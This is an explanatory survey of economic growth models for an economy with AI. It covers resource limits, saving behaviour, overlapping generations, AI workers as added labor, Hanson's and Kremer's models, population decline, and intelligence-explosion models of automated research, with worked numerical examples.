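If resources are gross complements to other inputs, their low share of income today is weaker evidence that they won't limit growth, because the share rises as machines multiply. With an initial resource share of 5 percent and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between resources and other inputs, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. By the time output has grown tenfold, resource owners receive half of all income. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach the 20-fold limit in about 16 years. With a σ of 0.8, the limit is 160,000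 times the starting level, which would allow a very long boom.

Near the ceiling set by resources, output can grow only as fast as technology raises output per unit of resources. In the estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is well below one over short periods but significantly higher over long ones. They take this to suggest that resource-saving technology has so far kept resources' share of income low.

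Resource limits hurt wages more than output. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a 5 percent resource share, if technology improves only the machines, wages rise in the long run only when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 20. They fall when σ is above 20, including under perfect substitution.

### Whether people would save enough

A falling saving rate could in principle cancel the effect of any improvement in the machines. Better machines also raise the interest rate, and people with a high return on their savings might decide they can afford to save less.

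Trammell and Korinek answer with the Euler equation, the standard rule for how someone who can save divides consumption between now and later:

growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

In this equation, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (It is unrelated to the η for data.) When η is 2, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth a quarter as much to them. Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future.

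In the AK economy the interest rate is A − δ. With A at 0.25, depreciation (δ) at 4 percent, impatience at 1 percent and η at 2, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, which requires people to save 56 percent of output. If A doubles, the saving rate falls slightly, to 53 percent, and growth rises to 22.5 percent. As A keeps rising, the saving rate approaches 1/η, which is one half here. A higher η lowers the saving rate, but the rate still levels off above zero as A rises, so growth keeps increasing.

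Saving rates like these are far above those of today's rich countries, but fast growth may not require them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy able to buy AI workers for $15,000 each would grow by more than 30 percent a year with a saving rate of about 20 percent and no technical progress.

The reply fails if η rises without bound, and fast enough, as people get richer, so that they eventually see almost no point in consuming more. It also applies only to people who have capital and keep it. In an economy where each new generation starts with nothing but its wages, growth can stop even if every saver satisfies the Euler equation.

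### When only wages are saved

In the usual overlapping-generations model, people live for two periods. The young work and save part of their wages by buying machines. The old live off the machines and consume everything they have before they die. All investment therefore comes out of wages. This is harmless in most growth models because wages normally rise with the capital stock, but when machines replace workers, wages can fall and leave less to invest.

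*Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020) uses the production function Y = A · K^α · (L+N)^(1−α) with A set to one, where K is ordinary machines and N is robots that do the work of people. Savers buy whichever earns more, so the returns on K and N end up equal. This fixes the ratio of K to L+N, and therefore the wage. From then on, each additional unit of capital adds the same amount of output, as in the AK model.

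Yet the economy does not grow. The wage is constant, so saving is too, and each generation buys the same amount of capital per worker as the last. Suppose A is 10, α is 1/3 and the young save 37.5 percent of their wages, the fraction that follows from Gasteiger and Prettner's rate of impatience. The wage is then 5.3 units, and output per worker stays at 15.8 forever. With the same machines, output would nearly double every generation if people saved 37.5 percent of *all* income, including income from the machines.

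Gasteiger and Prettner report that stagnation still occurs when parents leave bequests, and when they care about their children as much as about themselves. These extensions are less convincing than the basic result because they depend on A being one. At that value and an α of 1/3, a unit of capital yields only 0.53 units over a generation, and machines that don't earn back their cost cannot sustain growth, whoever owns them. If people are equally impatient but A is higher, growth resumes once A exceeds about 3.2 in the version with equal concern for children and about 5 in the version with simple bequests. If people save only from their wages, by contrast, growth stops at any constant A.

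In other models of this family, better machines make wages fall outright. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, assume that the young are unskilled and compete with machines, while the old have skills that machines make more valuable. The young save half their wages and spend the savings on machines and on training. Then machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

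| | Before | At once | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |

The old enjoy a boom, but the young earn half as much as before and so save half as much. This leaves the next generation with fewer machines and skills and an even lower wage. Every generation after the boom is worse off over its lifetime than people were before the improvement.

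Output still ends up 25 percent higher, so workers are worse off even though the economy is larger. But this result depends on the exponent on the combined input of machines and unskilled labor. Sachs and Kotlikoff print an exponent of 0.5, while their figures match an exponent of 0.6. Solving their equations with 0.5 makes long-run output fall by 20 percent.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, work out when later generations lose. Firms can make the same good either with workers and ordinary machines or with robots alone. Better robots attract investment away from the machines that workers use. If a robot lasts one generation and makes q units in that time, the wage is

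wage = (1−α) · (α/q)^(α/(1−α))

When α is 1/3, doubling q cuts the wage by 29 percent, but people also earn more on their retirement savings. They lose overall if they save less than α/(1−α) of their wages, which is half when α is 1/3.

The outcome can be much better if people also make something that robots cannot, such as personal services, and households always spend a fixed share of their budget on it. As robot-made goods become plentiful, services become relatively more expensive, which can raise wages and saving. Once people no longer make any of the goods that robots can make, the capital stock changes by a constant factor every generation. If the young save 30 percent, half of spending goes to services and α is 0.33, that factor exceeds one when a robot can make more than 7.6 new robots in a generation, a return of about 7 percent a year over 30 years. The economy then grows forever.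 Below that threshold, the capital stock shrinks until people have to take back some of the robots' work.

Sachs and colleagues describe the resulting path of welfare as a "noisy U". A series of improvements in robots can make people worse off for several generations, until one more improvement starts permanent growth. In one simulation, however, taxing the capital income of the old at about 70 percent and giving the revenue to the young kept young people's income from falling and made every generation better off. The robot tax that Gasteiger and Prettner study can also raise income somewhat, but does not restart growth.

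Software can do similar damage. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which programmers write code, firms combine code with machines to make goods, and people provide services. At first, code lasts only one generation. Then an invention keeps 70 percent of it usable in the next. Programmers' pay rises because their work now lasts longer, and national income peaks at 7.8 percent above its old level. Later, the accumulated code competes with new programmers, and the young spend part of their savings buying old code instead of building machines. Wages end up 24.8 percent lower and national income 4.2 percent lower.

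These figures assume that the young save 20 percent of their income. When Benzell and colleagues raise the saving rate to 85 percent and change nothing else, national income ends up 16.8 percent higher. They treat code as rival here, arguing that firms often need tailored software, but the decline can also happen when code is nonrival.

Overlapping generations alone do not produce these losses. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also has young savers and old owners, but its AI complements workers overall. Better AI raises both wages and output, and the gain in output is largest at first. Wages fall only if AI substitutes for labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

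The two-period models assume that only wages are saved, and economists disagree about how realistic this is. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* criticizes a model of automation with a single representative household for missing the harm to future generations. Benzell and colleagues likewise argue that the decline in their model could not occur with one infinitely lived household, and that the evidence is strongly against the family altruism that would justify assuming one. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital, the reverse of what the two-period models assume. Gasteiger and Prettner call the choice between the two kinds of model an empirical question and say they do not consider stagnation the likely outcome.

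Owners of capital don't have to save very much for the stagnation to disappear. When capital earns a constant return, growth continues if the fraction of final wealth that owners pass on, times the amount one unit of capital grows into over a generation, is greater than one. At a return of 5 percent a year, one unit becomes 3.4 units in 25 years, so owners need to pass on about 30 percent of their final wealth. At 7 percent, they need to pass on only 18 percent.

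## When AI adds to the workforce

In Solow's model, the economy eventually grows as fast as its labor force. The human labor force has never grown by more than a few percent a year. If an AI worker can do anything a person can, the labor force becomes L + N, people plus AI workers, and long-run growth depends on what makes N grow.

### AI workers that multiply at a given rate

The first case takes the growth rate of the workforce as given. In Jones's semi-endogenous model, output is Y = K^α · (A · (L+N))^(1−α), and a fixed share of all workers, human and AI, does research. Adding AI workers has the same effect as faster population growth. If the workforce grows at rate n, technology again grows at (λ/β) · n in the long run, and total output grows at n + (λ/β) · n. With λ/β at 1/3 and a workforce that grows by 25 percent a year, technology grows by 8.3 percent a year and output by 33.3 percent.

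The result changes a great deal if AI workers do only one of the two jobs. Here are the long-run rates when the number of people is constant and AI workers multiply by 25 percent a year:

| AI workers make | Growth of technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Goods only | 0 | 25% |
| Ideas only | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Both | 8.3% | 33.3% |

Semi-endogenous models usually take many decades to approach their long-run growth rate, but they approach it sooner when the workforce grows quickly. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the growth rate of technology rises from 2 percent a year to more than 4 percent within five years and to 6.6 percent after ten.

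When AI adds to the workforce, output per person grows much faster than output per worker, although the two normally grow at about the same rate. After ten years at the long-run rates, output is 28 times its starting level and the workforce, including AI workers, is 12 times as large, so output per worker has risen 2.3-fold. If the number of people hasn't changed, output per person has risen 28-fold. Wages follow output per worker, because a person earns no more than an AI worker that does the same job. Someone who lives on wages alone therefore has 2.3 times their starting income, while average income is up 28-fold, and the owners of AI and other capital receive the difference. Anyone who quotes "income per head" from such a model should say whether the count includes AI workers.

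The acceleration starts slowly if AI workers are rare. The workforce grows at the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by the number of each. With one AI worker per hundred people, AI growth of 25 percent a year initially adds only a quarter of a percentage point to workforce growth, and AI workers take 18 years to match the number of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this arithmetic to research. It estimates that total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labor grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor, so growth in total research effort speeds up sharply once AI's share is large.

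Hardware has grown much faster than 25 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, AI workers would go from one per hundred people to one per person in just over four years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 reports that the capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for computing capacity. But in this model, computing power counts as labor only when the software can do the whole job.

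The economy also has to pay for the added AI workers. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at under 2 percent of US output. If that spending doubled every year while the rest of the economy grew as usual, it would exceed all of US output within six years. On the long-run path above, the economy can afford a workforce that keeps growing by 25 percent a year, since output grows faster than the workforce. But a modeler who assumes such a rate from the first year has to check whether the economy can afford it that early.

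### When firms start to buy AI workers

The alternative is to let firms decide. Trammell and Korinek do this in a model inspired by Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Firms can use capital as equipment, E, or turn it into AI workers at a price of p units of capital each, so that K = E + p · N. Output is

Y = A · E^α · (L+N)^(1−α)

One more unit of equipment adds α · Y/E to output. The same unit spent on AI buys 1/p of a worker, which adds (1−α) · Y/(p · (L+N)). Before anyone has built an AI worker, E equals K and N is zero, so the AI worker is the better purchase when

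K/L > p · α/(1−α)

Firms buy AI workers only when capital per worker exceeds the price of one AI worker times α/(1−α). In the small economy with 800 machines, 100 workers and α at 1/3, capital per worker is 8, so firms start buying when the price falls below 16. At a price of 16, an AI worker earns the human wage of 1.33, which gives the same return per unit of capital as ordinary machines.

For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu use a capital stock of $70 trillion and a labor force of 165 million, which is about $424,000 of capital per worker. With α at 1/3, the threshold price for a machine that can do everything an average worker does is twice that, or about $850,000.

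Hanson adds a reason for firms to delay buying AI workers. If the price halves every two years, a machine bought today loses about 35 percent of its value a year because newer ones are cheaper, and it must earn back that loss as well as the return on ordinary capital. With US output of $29 trillion, ordinary capital adds about 14 cents of output per dollar each year and a worker adds about $117,000, so firms would wait until the price of an AI worker fell to about $240,000.

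Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one brain-equivalent worker costs $15,000, far below either figure. If that is even roughly right, hardware is already cheap enough for the economy to reach this threshold. The obstacle is that no AI can yet do everything an average worker does, including physical work.

Automation can still happen if the price of the machines never falls, because capital per worker rises as the economy grows. If a machine that could fully replace a worker always cost $2 million and capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year, firms would start buying the machines after 43 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build such machines at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

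Once firms are buying, they keep the ratio of equipment to workers at p · α/(1−α), and output becomes a sum:

Y = r · K + w · L

Here r is what one more unit of capital adds and w is the wage, with w = r · p. This is the perfect-substitutes economy of the previous section, so it behaves like an AK economy, with long-run growth of s · r − δ whenever that number is positive. With A = 1, 20 percent saving, 4 percent depreciation and a constant number of people, the price of AI workers determines everything else:

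| Price of an AI worker | Output from one more unit of capital | Wage | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 12.8% |

Firms buy AI workers at any price below 16, but growth lasts only if the price is below about 4.3. At a price of 8, firms would convert a third of their capital into 33 AI workers, and output would rise from 200 to 212 units. Output would then grow to 313 units and stop there, compared with 224 if AI workers did not exist. Lasting growth would need cheaper AI workers, more saving or a rising A. Trammell and Korinek assume that A keeps rising, in which case r rises with it and growth eventually accelerates.

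In the comparison with immigration, wages eventually recover. Immigrants with a different mix of skills would even raise the total wages of the native-born, although people in the occupations the immigrants enter can lose. The wage column differs because AI workers, like the robots in the model of Sachs and colleagues, draw investment away from equipment, which immigrants don't do. Wages here therefore don't recover on their own. Halving the price of AI workers cuts the wage by 21 percent. If the price halves every two years, A has to grow by nearly 12 percent a year to keep wages level.

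### Hanson's jump from 4 to 45 percent

Hanson's own model has a falling price of computers at its center. Labor has an exponent of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02, and all other capital, including skills, 0.5. These add up to 0.77 and not to one, so there are diminishing returns even to doubling everything. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, computer prices fall by 34.7 percent (a halving every two years), and nothing wears out. Growth before machines can replace people is

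(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3 percent a year

Once machines can do human work, labor's exponent moves from the population term to the computer term, and the denominator shrinks because investment can now supply labor too:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.77) = 45 percent a year

Output then doubles every 18 months. Hanson calls the parameters conservative, and in one respect they are, since constant returns would give faster growth. But most of the jump comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If computers stopped getting cheaper once they could replace people, the second formula would give growth of 1/0.23, or 4.3 percent, which is no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be 25 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30 percent with constant prices only because their exponents sum to one.

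Hanson also holds the interest rate constant, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. (In Trammell and Korinek's model, the return on capital rises as AI workers get cheaper, which reduces the fall in wages.) The number of machine workers more than doubles every year, while each one earns less. Consumption per human can still rise almost as fast as output if people keep a fixed fraction of the capital. Wages can also rise again if people insist that humans provide some services. If these services keep labor's exponent at 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

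In a second version of the model, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Hanson finds that if this advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computers go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. That figure assumes that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year. At 2 percent, the same formula gives six years.

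Hanson's most extreme results come from assuming that technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the exponent on computers by the same amount, shortens the doubling time of output from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. A result this sensitive to small changes in the exponent is useless as a forecast, but it shows how near an economy that learns from experience can be to a tipping point. Hanson cited a projection from historical trends that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

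### When output produced people

Firms that buy AI workers stop when one more would only just pay for itself. Human populations once followed a similar rule. In Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), people multiply until income per person falls to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Land is fixed, and if it earns a third of output, then

Y = A · L^(2/3), so income per person = A · L^(−1/3)

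For income to stay at that level, L must rise in proportion to A³, so the population grows three times as fast as technology. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, which makes the growth rate of A equal to θ · L. Together these give

growth rate of L = 3 · θ · L

Population growth is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic case. More people have more ideas, the ideas feed more people, and each round is faster than the last. Kremer's data run from one million B.C. to 1990:

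| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 B.C. | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across 37 such periods, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The early figures are rough guesses from archaeology, but Kremer finds the same pattern in the data after 200 B.C. and in three other data sets. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about how reliable the data are and whether the acceleration was gradual.

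Kremer also uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 B.C. rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the order of their land areas, and on Flinders Island everyone had died out. The chance of a random ranking matching that order is 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's calibrated model also predicts that population density in the Americas would be about a sixth of what it actually was.

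A 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated the same pattern to an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The loop broke because there is a limit to how fast population can grow. Once ideas came faster than people could multiply, income per person rose, and richer people had fewer children. AI workers would close the loop again, and their numbers aren't held to the few percent a year that limits human population growth.

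The long historical speedup in population growth is weaker evidence about present-day research than it may seem. In Kremer's more general version, the population growth rate is proportional to population, L, raised to the power λ − β · (land's share). Kremer combines the historical pattern with modern growth rates to get λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which puts the returns to research (λ/β) at 2, six times the one third that Jones uses. Setting λ = 1 and β = 3 matches Jones's figure. With those values and a land share of one third, the exponent is zero and the pre-industrial population would have grown at a constant rate, but its growth would still have accelerated if land's share were one tenth.

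### What happens when the population shrinks

If economic growth depends on a growing population, a shrinking population would hurt growth. Births per 100 people fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), and the United Nations projects a sustained decline in world population by the second half of this century. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) gives current fertility rates of 1.57 children per woman in the United States, 1.02 in China and 0.72 in South Korea. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two children per woman. China's population is projected to fall from 1.42 billion to 639 million by 2100, or about 1 percent a year.

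Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what such a decline does to ideas. Let the population, and with it the number of researchers, shrink at rate d, and let g be the initial growth rate of technology. Then technology never rises above a ceiling:

final A / initial A = (1 + β · g/(λ · d))^(1/β), or e^(g/d) when β is zero

With g and d both at 1 percent, the ceiling is 2.7 times today's level in Romer's model. It is 1.59 times with estimates of β = 3 and λ = 1, and 1.91 times with β = 2 and λ = 3/4. Living standards level off at this ceiling while the population keeps falling toward zero, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result.

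Jones gives half-lives of 85 to 250 years for this process, meaning the time until technology has made half of its remaining gains. These numbers match Jones's formulas only if the population falls by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, the half-lives are about 50 to 100 years. Other authors have repeated the original range, including Almeida and colleagues, who mistakenly present it as the time until world GDP growth drops to zero when the population falls by 1 percent a year.

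Some evidence suggests that falling birth rates help growth. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that countries with lower birth rates have had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. The NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* reports that those countries also patent more labor-saving technology. This fits the threshold for buying AI workers, since fewer workers mean more capital for each one. But these findings don't test Jones's result. Because ideas cross borders, his result depends on the total population of all the countries that produce them, and that population grew throughout the period.

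### AI researchers in a shrinking population

Jones mentions AI as one way the prediction could fail. Trammell and Korinek estimate how many researchers it could add. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second and that AI software is as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years.

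The count depends on the software assumption. If AI needs ten times as much computation as a brain, the same chips run 1 million researchers. The count also assumes that the chips do nothing but research. But a brain-equivalent that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

Would they be enough? Take 10 million human researchers whose number falls by 1 percent a year, with technology initially growing by 1 percent, λ = 1 and β = 3. The table compares the level of technology, starting from 1, with no AI, with a fixed 10 million AI researchers, and with 1 million AI researchers whose number grows by 5 percent a year:

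| Year | No AI | 10 million, fixed | 1 million, growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 2.27 |
| 200 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 11 |

The fixed group of 10 million removes the ceiling, but growth keeps slowing and falls to 0.23 percent a year after a century. The smaller group, which grows 5 percent a year, starts well behind but ends far ahead, with technology growth approaching 1.67 percent a year. The size of today's chip stock therefore matters less in the long run than whether it keeps growing, and it has recently grown far faster than 5 percent a year.

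But 5 percent a year forever is a strong assumption when people have to pay for the chips. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises and falls with output, but making goods still requires people, then both output and the research budget depend on a shrinking workforce. Starting from the same 1 percent growth, technology stops at 1.73 times its starting level, only slightly above the 1.59 it reaches without AI. A large initial jump in research capacity would raise that ceiling but not remove it. The ceiling disappears if AI workers can also make goods cheaply enough to pass the second threshold, because the research budget then no longer depends on the number of people.

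## When AI adds to the stock of ideas

An AI worker needs its own chip, but every factory can use its discoveries at the same time, so those discoveries belong in A, the stock of ideas. AI can add to A directly, or it can change the equation for how new ideas are produced. Only a change in the equation can alter long-run growth, and many such changes leave it unaffected.

### A single addition to A

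Suppose an AI system produces a batch of designs that doubles A overnight and then stops. In an economy with Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α) and α at 1/3, output rises by 59 percent at once and by a total of 100 percent once investment catches up. If technology otherwise improves at a steady rate set outside the model, output then stays twice as high as it would have been but grows no faster than before.

In Jones's model, even the higher level fades if the number of researchers keeps growing. Multiplying both sides of the ideas production function by β · A^β gives

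yearly change in A^β = β · θ · R^λ

The right side does not contain A, so a one-time addition of ideas adds a fixed amount to A^β, and that amount becomes a smaller share of the total as research continues. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, doubling A initially cuts its growth rate to an eighth, from 0.33 to 0.04 percent, because the easier ideas have already been found. Technology starts 100 percent above its old path, but is only 53 percent above it after a century and 25 percent after two.

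This assumes that AI finds ideas people would have found later. If it finds ideas people would never have found, the modeler should give those ideas a separate factor in the production function, and the lead is permanent.

A one-time improvement in research has a more durable effect, but when β is positive it still raises only the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate. Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research, with machines doing some tasks and people doing the rest. If σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, raising the automated share from half to three quarters quadruples what human researchers contribute, just as it did in goods production. With β at 3, technology ends up 59 percent higher and then grows at its old rate. The same step would permanently quadruple the growth rate if β were zero.

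### Software that improves itself

The best-known argument for explosive growth in ideas comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that it would design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

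In the simplest model of this process, AI software is the only thing that changes, and the ideas production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. In this table, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year:

| β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
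| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| −0.1 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 4 | infinite | no value |

Good's premise holds in every row, since each machine designs a better one. The explosion happens only when β is below zero, which makes each doubling arrive sooner than the last. With β at 0.5, the software improves forever, but its growth rate keeps falling.

Whether β could be negative for AI depends on why ideas get harder to find, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons. First, researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier. An AI that can absorb far more of the existing knowledge might escape this burden. Second, people find the easy ideas first, and this would hold back an AI too. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find.

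The β in this equation combines two opposing forces, which causes confusion between papers. Better software does more research, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. With Ord's definition of AI labor as computing power, C, times software efficiency, A, the two forces appear separately:

growth rate of A = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the condition for an explosion is now that λ exceeds β. This is the same condition as before, because the β in the table corresponds to β − λ here. The condition may appear as "β is negative" in one paper and "λ is above β" in another, depending on whether research input already contains A.

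An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows how much depends on how hard ideas are to find. Digital researchers keep improving computer chips, and every doubling of chip speed doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The model is the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 0. But chip research has needed more and more labor, so β = 0 is wrong.

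Even a λ above β may not produce an explosion, because more copies of a weak researcher cannot always replace a good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard equation allows enough first-year computer science students to outperform a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the research AI gets out of each unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. With computing power and human staff fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outweigh β. Efficiency alone is not enough because people become the bottleneck in the tasks AI can't do, and capability alone is not enough because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which are based on recent trends. This figure is the share of assumed parameter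 combinations that meet them, not the probability of an explosion.

### Machines do the research and people make the goods

Software needs hardware to run on, and the economy can buy more machines for research as it gets richer. Trammell and Korinek study an economy in which machines can do all the research, while making goods still requires people.

In this economy, capital grows in line with output, and output per worker grows in line with A, so capital is proportional to A · L. If research input is proportional to capital, the ideas production function becomes

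growth rate of A = θ · (A·L)^λ · A^(−β) = θ · L^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. With a constant population, growth from this loop slows toward zero if λ is below β, is exponential if the two are equal, and is hyperbolic if λ is above β.

Here is the level of technology when it starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year, assuming capital keeps pace with output:

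| Who does research | λ | β | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed number | 1 | 3 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| Machines | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Machines | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Machines | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | infinite |

(If A multiplies everything, as in Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), the threshold is λ/(1−α) above β. Since the estimate of λ/β also differs between the two versions, a modeler who mixes them can produce an explosion out of nothing.)

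With β at three times λ, automating research clearly does not cause an explosion. It does raise long-run growth if the population grows. Capital then grows at the growth rate of A plus n, and steady growth requires

λ · (growth rate of A + n) = β · (growth rate of A), so growth rate of A = n · λ / (β − λ)

When machines replace people in all research, long-run technology growth rises from a third to half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

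Growth can be much faster for a while because the economy can quickly move resources into research, and this surge matters far more to people alive today than the change in the long-run rate. If every Nvidia chip did research and the number of chips kept doubling every ten months, Trammell and Korinek's count of virtual researchers implies that total research input would reach ten times today's human input in less than three years. Suppose research input jumps tenfold on the day of automation and then grows with capital. In the economy with 1 percent population growth, technology growth jumps from 0.33 to 3.3 percent a year, then falls to 2.2 percent after ten years, 1.0 percent after fifty and 0.73 percent after a century. By then technology is 3.5 times its starting level, compared with 1.4 times without automation.

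The speedup in research may also become permanent. Trammell and Korinek argue that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can replace people in making goods, and the assumption that people still make them would then no longer hold.

Partial automation gives intermediate results. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is exactly one and machines do a fraction m of the tasks, long-run growth in A is λ · n / (β − λ · m). With λ at 1, β at 3 and half the tasks automated, technology grows by 0.4 percent a year. Almeida and colleagues repeat an example from Jones with a lower β of 0.66, in which automating half of research would raise growth from 1.5 to 6.25 percent a year. Growth would rise without limit as the automated share approached 66 percent.

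Modelers have to be more careful when σ is below one. Aghion and colleagues consider AI that takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. Researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so their effective input grows even if their number doesn't. With σ at 0.5 and 2 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, effective input per researcher grows by about 4 percent a year. Adding 1 percent population growth and dividing by a β of 3 seems to give technology growth of 1.67 percent a year, more than full automation would produce.

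The calculation fails because it assumes that machines are always plentiful. Capital would grow by only 2.67 percent a year while effective labor grows by 5 percent, so machines become the bottleneck and growth settles at 0.5 percent. Aghion and colleagues state when their formula holds, and it does hold when β is below one.

### Why AI research might have better returns

Long-run growth in the fully automated case depends heavily on the returns to research, λ/β. If the population grows at 1 percent, the economy grows at 0.5 percent when λ/β is one third and at 9 percent when it is 0.9. Once the ratio reaches one, there is no steady growth rate. The estimate of one third is based on human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might have higher returns.

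People have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas a larger AI budget can pay for either more small systems or one bigger, well-connected system. Doubling AI resources may therefore duplicate less work than doubling the number of people, which means a higher λ. Trammell and Korinek compare this to cities. Someone who assumed that every person needed a separate farm would underestimate what a larger population can do.

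A second argument, about β, starts from Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model of discovery as the combination of existing ideas. The number of possible combinations grows enormously as ideas accumulate, but most are useless, and a person can consider only a few ideas at once. The limits of the human mind may therefore be part of why new ideas are hard to find. If so, β would be lower for an AI that can examine larger combinations and predict which are worth testing.

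AI could also avoid a decline in the average quality of researchers. As a larger share of the population goes into research, the additional researchers may be less talented than the earlier ones, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ/β would be about 3/5 without this decline. At that value, automating research raises technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, a large increase but not explosive growth.

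However, copies of one model share the same biases, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. So a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human teams, but says they are much less diverse today.

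AI can also increase researchers' workload. Almeida and colleagues cite a study of bioscience laboratories in which digital tools and robots left scientists with more data to check and more machines to supervise. The study covered tools that assist people, so it is weak evidence about research that needs no people.

Estimates for chips and software are well above one third, and some exceed one. If those values applied to all research, automating research would cause explosive growth even if people still made every good.

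The most serious reply to all these arguments is that research needs data as well as thought. Trammell and Korinek suggest that much progress comes from "learning by doing", in which people gain information by making and using things. AI developers could draw on the text already on the internet, but further progress may require new data from people at work. If data and research labor are complements, then even with a huge number of AI researchers, progress would eventually be limited by how quickly the economy produces new information.

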